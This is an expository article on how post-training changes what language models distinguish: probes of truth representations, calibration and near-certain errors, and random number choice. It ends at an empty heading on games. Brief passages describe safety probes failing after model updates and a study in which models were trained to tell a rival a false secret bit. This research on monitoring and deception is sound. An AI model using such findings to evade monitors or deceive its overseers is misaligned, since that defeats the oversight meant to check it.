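# Distinctions a base model draws that post-training blurs or erases

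## Base models, post-training and how a distinction is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for text. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer, three more questions or the rest of a forum page, depending on what is likely in that kind of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and it turns the base model into an assistant.

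To predict text well, a base model has to distinguish, among other things, true claims from false ones, reliable answers from guesses, and one writer from another. After post-training, the model's answers sometimes reflect these distinctions less well and sometimes better. Where they do worse, post-training may have destroyed the distinction, shifted it within the network, or only kept it out of the answers. Telling these cases apart requires attention to what each stage of training does and where the distinction is measured.

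### What each stage of training optimises

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and pretraining adjusts the network to lower the log loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow each context, so the model can lower its loss by representing any feature of the context that shifts those frequencies. Training corpora can run to tens of trillions of tokens (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025, *TuCo*). In such a corpus, "The city of Bokaro is in" mostly precedes "India", and a network that has learned this fact has a lower loss on the next word.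 But the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so where writers commonly repeat an error, predicting the error gives the lower loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on example dialogues. The loss is usually computed only on the assistant's turns.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For each answer, let r be the log of its probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under the starting model. DPO lowers the loss −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where β scales the difference and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between r(y⁺) and r(y⁻), so the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

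In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers. A scoring model trained on human preferences, or an automatic check such as a unit test, gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The model is now trained to earn reward rather than to match frequencies in a body of text, which strongly affects how it spreads probability across possible answers.

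Developers run these stages in different orders. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatically checkable rewards, while the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through RL before DPO. Both developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) after every stage. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could therefore trace changes in judgment to individual stages, most often SFT.

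The stages also seem to change the network's internal activity by very different amounts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares this activity on the same prompts before and after training. After SFT on 800,000 samples from a stronger reasoning model, its cosine similarity to the base model's activity was 0.79 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. In a preliminary run, the similarity was 0.9998 or higher for the RL checkpoints available for those base models.

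### Three places to look for a distinction

A distinction is a difference between two kinds of input or answer that someone can recover from the model's answers, probabilities or activations. For example, a model may separate the true sentence "The city of Bokaro is in India" from the false sentence "The city of Bokaro is in China".

One way to test whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones is to ask it. Laubrock asked "Is the following statement true or false?" and measured the probabilities of the two answer words instead of using a written reply. The score was log P(True) − log P(False), averaged over both orders in which a prompt can name the options. These log-odds contain more information than the more probable word alone. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the correct label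 Z is 0 or 1 and the model's scores for the two options are 0 and Z − 2. Option 0 always scores higher, but Z can be recovered exactly from the second score. Similarly, a model that answers "False" to every sentence about a city, but by a smaller margin when the sentence is true, still distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

One can also test a base model without asking it a question, by comparing the log probabilities it assigns to the two Bokaro sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This comparison is the closest to what pretraining optimised, but it is easy to misread because common words raise a sentence's probability whether or not the sentence is true. Using pairs that differ in one word reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since "China" and "India" are not equally frequent.

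The last place to measure a distinction is inside the network. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). These vectors are called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To train one, researchers record the vector x at a chosen layer for a few hundred labelled sentences, then fit weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Tsatsos points out that such a probe detects only movement along w, so the activations can shift in any perpendicular direction without changing the score. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler method. They subtract the mean activation of false statements from the mean activation of true ones and call the result the "truthfulness direction".

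### AUROC and d′

Each of these methods gives every sentence a score. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true sentence scores above a randomly drawn false one, with ties counted as half. With 100 true and 100 false sentences, there are 10,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means that the score ranks 8,000 of them correctly. Ranking at random would give 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so a general lean towards one answer does not change it.

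Some studies report sensitivity, or d′, which psychologists use for human observers. It expresses the separation between the classes in units of their spread:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z is the normal quantile, the point on a standard normal curve below which the given share of cases lies. For an AUROC of 0.80, z is 0.842 and d′ is about 1.19. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.20 gives −1.19. A clearly negative d′ means that the scores run in the wrong order, which a bias towards one answer cannot produce. Perfect sorting would give an infinite d′, so d′ is capped according to the size of the test set. The cap is 4.54 for Laubrock's 748 pairs of statements.

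### What a drop can mean

A score may separate the city sentences less well in the assistant than in the base model. If the score came from a probe, the first thing to check is whether the probe still fits the model. Researchers can train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another (a frozen probe), or train a new one on the second checkpoint (a refitted probe). If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the assistant still represents the distinction, but differently from the base model.

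Probes trained on one version of a model often do worse on an updated version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-relevant properties and then updated the two models they were trained on, both of which were already assistants. Fine-tuning cut the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of the tests, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision did so in at most about 3 per cent. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss; *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a median of 98 per cent from Duan. *Operating-Point Failure* also found a milder problem in its own experiments, where a frozen probe had nearly the same AUROC as a refitted one but its old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms.

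A frozen probe can still work after the direction it was trained to detect has moved. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors. The AUROC of the frozen probes changed by at most about 0.03 on the prompt set their training data came from and about 0.05 on an independent set.

Mixed results are harder to interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through RL on programming tasks and tested whether a probe could recover which task a prompt had assigned to which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The experiment cannot determine whether the rest of the information was lost or a linear probe can no longer reach it.

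If probes succeed but the model's answers fail, the fault lies in the readout, the step by which the network turns what it represents into an answer. This happened with negated sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models. Laubrock's probes separated true sentences from false ones with a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible score. The models' own answers reached only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, which means Apertus tended to rank false sentences above true ones. SFT raised the answers to 3.36 and 4.54 respectively, and the probes still scored 4.54 in the final models. Post-training therefore repaired the readout for negated sentences, but the same study found that it damaged the readout for judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

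The strongest claim is that training has erased a distinction, and the evidence for it is that a well-trained probe fails even after being refitted to the changed model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which training pushed a model's internal states towards reconstructions of those states. Probes lost accuracy even when they were freshly trained, although the model predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance does not guarantee that a distinction survives.

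A probe may fail only because it is too weak, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical result that the activations in an idealised transformer, the type of network behind these models, preserve everything about the input. A powerful enough probe could therefore, in principle, reconstruct the sentence and look up Bokaro itself. Probes test how easily the information can be reached, and "erased" always means that a probe of some stated kind cannot reach it.

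The choice of examples used to fit a probe can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies, where the prescribed answer is the true bit, scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Refitting can mislead as well, because a difference between the scores of two refitted probes can come from the probes themselves. When Jayabahu refitted an ally-only probe for each of 14 prompts to one unchanged model, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

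A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common view that simple probes reveal features the model uses and complex ones may not, but cautions that such inferences are not all equally well supported. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and check whether this changes the answer.

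### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed a theory of what these measurements should show well before most of them were made. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, from their paper *LIMA* (2023), a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen examples, with no RL. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43 per cent of comparisons.

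If the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave what the network computes about the Bokaro sentence roughly unchanged and alter only how the network uses it to produce an answer. Probes should still detect the distinction even when the answers get better or worse. Evidence that post-training erases many such distinctions would count against the hypothesis.

Later results are mixed. Du and colleagues patched activations between true and false statements to map where in the network facts affect the answer. The maps for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Base activations also nearly always worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained model. Post-trained activations often failed in the base model, which suggests that post-training had added new representations.

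Other studies test abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more fine-tuning data, following a power law, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what their aligned versions had learned. The base models then gave safe, non-toxic answers but still trailed the aligned versions on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

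The dispute is partly over words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measured the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. Reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and after post-training far shorter programs reached the same level. On this account, the base model already has much of the ability, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

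The hypothesis seems about half right for distinctions. Laubrock found that frozen probes mostly kept working at the positions of the text being judged and lost accuracy where the answer forms. But the changes that produced the new answers reached into the early and middle layers, well below the layers one would associate with format.

### The prompt as a confound

Many comparisons of base models with assistants use different prompt formats for the two. The base model receives plain text, while the assistant usually receives the question in a chat template, which adds special markers for the speakers' turns and often a system instruction. Because the format alone can change the answers, a difference between the two models may come from either the training or the prompt.

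The wording of a prompt can have a large effect, and the effect can differ between a base model and its post-trained version. When Laubrock put the negated statement before the question instead of after it, d′ in the base models fell from 0.80 to −0.14 for OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to −2.13 for Apertus. The fine-tuned versions hardly changed, so reordering the prompt increased the apparent benefit of post-training by about one unit of d′.

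A fair comparison gives both models the same prompt. Laubrock based the main conclusions on identical plain prompts and marked comparisons across formats as confounded. Tsatsos used raw text without a template, so every model in a family received the same tokens. The test is still not neutral, because a plain prompt takes the assistant out of the format it trained on, and a base model may not treat the prompt as a question at all. The base versions of Google's Gemma 3 assign only 18 to 32 per cent of their probability to "True" and "False" combined, which makes their log-odds hard to trust. Worked examples in the prompt can help. Du and colleagues put two true and two false statements, each with its answer, before the statement they were testing.

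## Knowing and guessing: confidence that matches accuracy

A language model asked who wrote an obscure novel will usually give a name, whether or not its training data made the answer clear. A remembered name and a guessed one can look the same in the output, but the model's probabilities may differ. It may put nearly all the probability on one name if the fact was common in the training text, and spread it over several names if it was not. Researchers have probably measured this distinction between knowing and guessing more than any other that post-training affects.

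Measuring it takes a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. A model is calibrated if the two agree on average, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. The usual summary of any disagreement is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps:

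ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · |accuracy − average confidence|

### Two kinds of damage

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.5, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is zero. The table shows two ways training could change the confidence scores without changing the answers.

| | Confidence where 45 of 50 are right | Confidence where 25 of 50 are right | ECE | AUROC |
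|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.74 |
| Flattened | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Inflation leaves gaps of 0.09 and 0.30, for an average (ECE) of 0.195. The better-known answers still score higher, so the AUROC for right against wrong answers doesn't change. Anyone with enough marked answers could work out that a score of 0.99 corresponds to 90% accuracy and 0.80 to 50%, then rescale the scores to correct them. Flattening gives a slightly worse ECE of 0.25, but no rescaling can separate the known answers from the guesses, because they all have the same score.

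Replacing every 0.95 with 0.70 would bring the ECE back to zero, so a low ECE can mean very little. The Brier score is a stricter test. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.17 for the original scores and 0.21 for a constant 0.70.

Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They can use the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a number the model states in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another. Chatbot users normally see only the text the model writes.

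### Calibration as a by-product of predicting text

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early evidence that language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions can be well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers, using the probability of "True" as the confidence, and found that more worked examples in the prompt improved calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback and found worse calibration afterwards. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from smaller models with public weights.

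In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token, so calibrated next-token probabilities are enough to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. Free answers are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share one meaning but split the probability between them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in meanings. They showed a model five worked examples and a question, sampled 50 answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching was not enough. Semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", it is 0.7. If the model is semantically calibrated, the largest group is right on 70 per cent of the questions where its semantic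 confidence is 0.7.

Pretraining does not target this quantity directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the log loss controls it indirectly. Suppose that where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its largest group is right only 60 per cent of the time. An easy correction is to scale down the probability of every answer in the largest group, however it is worded, on all such questions until the group's total is 0.6, and scale up all other answers to fill the gap. The part of the loss that depends on which group contains the right answer then falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. They prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss.

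They then assume that pretraining makes every correction the network could easily learn. Theory only partly supports this, but the assumption is fairly modest because it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall.

The correction is easy to learn if the network can predict how likely it is to end up at each answer, first from the question alone and then as it writes. In that case, the correction takes only a small addition to the network. The network needs this prediction from the start because a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust its first token to make Paris-type answers less likely. It doesn't need to be able to compute which answer is right.

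Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. DPO and RL may break calibration, because the argument covers only training on log loss. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, should break calibration even in base models, because the network can't predict at the outset which answer the reasoning will reach.

More than 650 experiments, on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems, largely support this. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated too, and across base models calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own final answers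 from the question alone. Where the add-on could learn to do this, the model was well calibrated. The add-ons did worst on chain-of-thought answers, where calibration error was also high.

Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the chains reached it. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right number and the others scatter, the semantic confidence is only 0.6, even though the model's most common answer is correct. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so their calibration on direct answers may not hold when they reason at length.

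Calibration to text also does not guarantee calibration to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that base models may fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

### What preference and reward training do to confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO, to separate the effects of the post-training stages. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Their argument predicts this, because SFT still trains with the log loss used in pretraining.

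A small example shows why reward has a different effect. Say that, on everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and answer B has 40 per cent. The log loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability 0.6. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that gives A with probability q earns on average

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

and this is highest at q = 1. Even a slight lead is worth turning into certainty. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits the effect (the exact formula belongs with the discussion of random choice).

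DPO has a similar tendency. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the slope of DPO's loss never reaches zero, no matter how far the preferred answer leads the rejected one. When they ran DPO on a Mistral-7B model for ten passes over the data, the expected calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent.

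*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the calibration error added by post-training from that added by the chat template. It tests six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and scores the probabilities of all four answer letters, not just the chosen one. The base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062. On the same plain prompt, the post-trained models averaged 0.193, and the chat template raised this to 0.220. The total increase varied greatly between developers' recipes. Llama 3.1 (70B) went from 0.057 to 0.109, while Gemma 3 (4B) went from 0.062 to 0.421. Accuracy rose in all six pairs.

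*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports poor calibration in a model it calls "Base", but the model's developer had already post-trained it. The model is Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, and Huang and colleagues list the same release as their instruction-tuned model. The pretrained network is a separate release called Qwen3-8B-Base. On competition mathematics, before the researchers gave it any RL, the model had an ECE of 0.311 when they took confidence from its probabilities and 0.435 when it stated its confidence. Because "Base" here means the starting point of the researchers' own training, these figures are not evidence about pretraining.

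The experiment does show how further RL affects a model that has already had post-training. Ma and colleagues used GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Accuracy rose from 49 to 60 per cent, and the ECE of the model's probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Much of this apparent improvement in calibration comes from the model being right more often. On one of the exams, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Across all five exams, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so the probabilities became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

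### Near-certain mistakes

An average such as ECE can hide the wrong answers that matter most in practice, those that no confidence threshold would catch. Huang and colleagues counted these by putting 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and called an answer near-certain if it scored at least 0.95. The table gives their results, and the third column is calculated from their counts.

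| Model | Near-certain wrong answers, base → tuned | Share of near-certain answers that are right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

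The number of near-certain errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the tuned models are near-certain much more often, including when they are right. The third column adjusts for this. When the score was 0.95 or more, the base models were right 96 or 97 per cent of the time, as well-calibrated models should be, while the tuned models were right 74 to 89 per cent of the time.

The exact sizes may be wrong because the paper's figures conflict. In the main comparison, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent, but in a breakdown in the same paper, its accuracy rises on both collections. Since ECE depends on accuracy, at least one set of ECE values must be wrong. Both sets of figures still show at least a tenfold rise in near-certain errors for every model they share, and a large rise in ECE.

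Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the weights rather than to the chat template, but their counts support this less well than they suggest. With the chat template, tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 near-certain errors in this test, against 63 for the base model. On a bare prompt it made 864, so dropping the template removed about half of the increase. The same change removed about two thirds of the increase in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B. The weights clearly matter, since even without the template every tuned model made at least four times as many of these errors as its base model. But the template seems to matter far more for these free answers than it did for the answer letters in MMLU.

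The paper also follows one family of models, Tülu 3, through every stage of training. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model made 63 near-certain errors, and the count rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RL with automatically checkable rewards. Over the same stages, the share of near-certain answers that were right fell from 96 per cent to 92, 88 and 87.

The first of those steps seems to conflict with the theory that SFT preserves calibration. One possible reason is that the two studies use different scores: one uses the token probabilities of a single answer, and the other uses agreement among 50 samples. Another possible reason is that log loss calibrates a model to the text it trains on. If the example dialogues nearly always contain a firm, correct answer, a model that matches them will give firm answers even to questions it can't answer correctly.

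### How much of the ranking survives

If post-training only raised the model's confidence, the damage could be repaired. Whether it also worsened the ranking of right answers above wrong ones depends on which score is used.

After post-training, guesses are much harder to tell from knowledge when confidence is measured by agreement between samples. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, and a wide spread should indicate a guess. Huang and colleagues report that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones, which is close to chance. Agreement is no sign of knowledge in tuned models because they repeat their mistakes. When the researchers resampled the near-certain errors with moderate randomness, 68 per cent came back as the same wrong name.

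The answer's own probability remains more informative. Among the tuned models' near-certain answers, those scored between 0.95 and 1, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B. The spread of the remaining probability over other tokens did slightly better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Discarding the least confident fifth of Mistral's near-certain answers raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 77.7 per cent.

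The activations contain more information about correctness than the output probabilities do. Huang and colleagues fitted new probes to Mistral-7B after ten passes of DPO, using 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers that the model gave with near-certainty. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 in the middle layers and 0.80 near the top, almost the same as before those ten passes. Huang and colleagues call the earlier model "Base", but the real Mistral base model made only 97 near-certain errors, far too few for this test, so the earlier model was most likely an already tuned checkpoint. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the first round of post-training removed any of this information. It is still evidence against erasure, because it shows that a tuned model can give a right and a wrong answer almost the same confidence while representing a difference between them that its output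 probabilities only partly reflect.

### Answers in the assistant's own turn

Post-trained models can state their confidence in words, and this stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. On MMLU, however, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was poorly calibrated in both base and post-trained models. They presented each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer and asked for the model's confidence as a percentage. The ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the post-trained models in chat format. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always replied "95%" would have an ECE of 0.70. A base model's good calibration is therefore mostly in its probabilities, and may not appear when the model is asked for a number.

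In the same experiments, the model was more confident in answers presented as its own. The researchers placed a proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 16 points when they measured it by the probability of "True", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

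The researchers inserted all four options one at a time, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn was enough to raise their confidence in it. The four options exclude one another, so the confidences should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to between 198 and 315 per cent in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135 and 243 per cent in the user's message.

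Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead make the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for that answer. Copying the model's answer into a user message before asking about it lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method, without retraining.

### Repairs made in training

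The most direct repair for DPO is to stop it from widening the gap between answers indefinitely. Huang and colleagues cap the gap that DPO rewards, and set the cap lower where the starting model is uncertain. After eight passes over the data, their version made 35 per cent fewer near-certain errors than standard DPO and kept its accuracy. After a single pass, the reduction was only 2 per cent. ECE still rose with the cap, from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes. The method mainly prevents harm from overlong training and does little about overconfidence already present at the start.

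Another approach is to return to log loss at the end of training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) gave a further round of SFT to Qwen3-4B, whose developer had finished its training with RL. Across seven benchmarks, the average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The rise in AUROC means that SFT did more than rescale the scores. They also trained the same starting model on the same data with GRPO and with DPO. ECE fell slightly, to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO, as accuracy improved, but the AUROC barely changed with GRPO, at 0.809, and dropped to 0.785 with DPO.

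The gain let an operator control how often the model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do this for a trivia question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model's scores clustered so tightly near 0 and 1 that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up from 25 to 31 per cent. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2 to 84 per cent.

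But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including the question "Is this answer correct?" that produced the confidence scores on three of them. The model learned to judge its answers on these kinds of question, but the test doesn't show whether it would be calibrated on other kinds, as base models are without such training.

RL can also reward well-calibrated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtract a Brier score from its reward. This penalty is the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the model loses 0.4 on average by stating a confidence of 1 but only 0.24 by stating 0.6, so it gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly.

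Ma and colleagues tested this method, called RLCR, against plain GRPO on five sets of competition problems. It cut the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 and raised the AUROC from 0.532 to 0.753. Accuracy fell slightly overall, from 57.4 to 56.5 per cent, and clearly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, from 40.0 to 32.8 per cent. They attribute the lower accuracy to a conflict in the training signal. In an overconfident model, a change that makes right answers more probable also tends to raise confidence, so the accuracy and calibration rewards pull the same weights in opposite directions.

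Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for closeness to a target. The target mixes the correctness of this answer with the share of right answers among the eight that the model sampled for the question. If five of the eight were right and this one was wrong, equal weights would give a target of 0.31. DCPO reached an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8 per cent, about the same as GRPO's best. The ECE here measures the confidence that the model states after its answer. The reward for the answer is still all or nothing, so the pressure towards overconfident answer probabilities remains.

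## Random choice: numbers, games and the effect of reward

When a model is asked for a random number, every number in the range is an equally good answer, so a well-calibrated model should give each the same probability, about 1/11 for an integer from 0 to 10. The network only has to assign these probabilities, because a separate sampling program supplies the randomness when it draws the next token. Tests of random choice therefore measure whether a model treats a question with many equally good answers differently from a question with one best answer.

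### Picking a number

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three come from the open Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final RL stage. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, from Meta, which also developed the base model. West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

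Every post-trained version favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models came much closer to an even spread. The χ² statistic, which measures how far the counts are from equal, was roughly ten or more times higher for the post-trained models. 7 was already the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training strengthened an existing preference.

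Making the sampling more random by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of all tokens, does not help much. West and Potts raised it until each 8B post-trained model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers the post-trained models chose were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra spread went to tokens that were not valid answers.

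The results change when a model writes ten numbers in one answer. A random sequence of ten integers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every post-trained model most often produced none. Avoiding repeats evens out the overall counts. At 70B, the three Tülu models had more even counts than the base model, with χ² values of 18.3 to 22.9 against 29.2, although Llama-Instruct was less even at 43.6. The Tülu sequences were still less random than the base model's, because the tenth number was unlikely to match any of the first nine. At 8B, the base model also had the most even counts, with a χ² of 13.9 against 52.3 or more for the others.

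*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 pairs of base and tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Ansari calculated the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities, which avoids sampling error, and reported the total variation distance from an even spread, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For integers from 1 to 30, the distance was greater in the tuned model in all 15 pairs. It rose from 0.063 to 0.520 in OLMo 2 (7B) and from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 (4B), where the tuned model put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on 17.

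Some of these habits resemble human ones. Ansari cites psychological studies in which 28 per cent of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models and 11 of 16 tests of base models. Base models also chose the two ends of a range less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never chose them. Tuning introduced the avoidance of round numbers. Between 1 and 100, the typical base model chose multiples of 10 about 92 per cent as often as uniform random choice would, while the typical tuned model almost never chose them.

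### Games against an informed opponent

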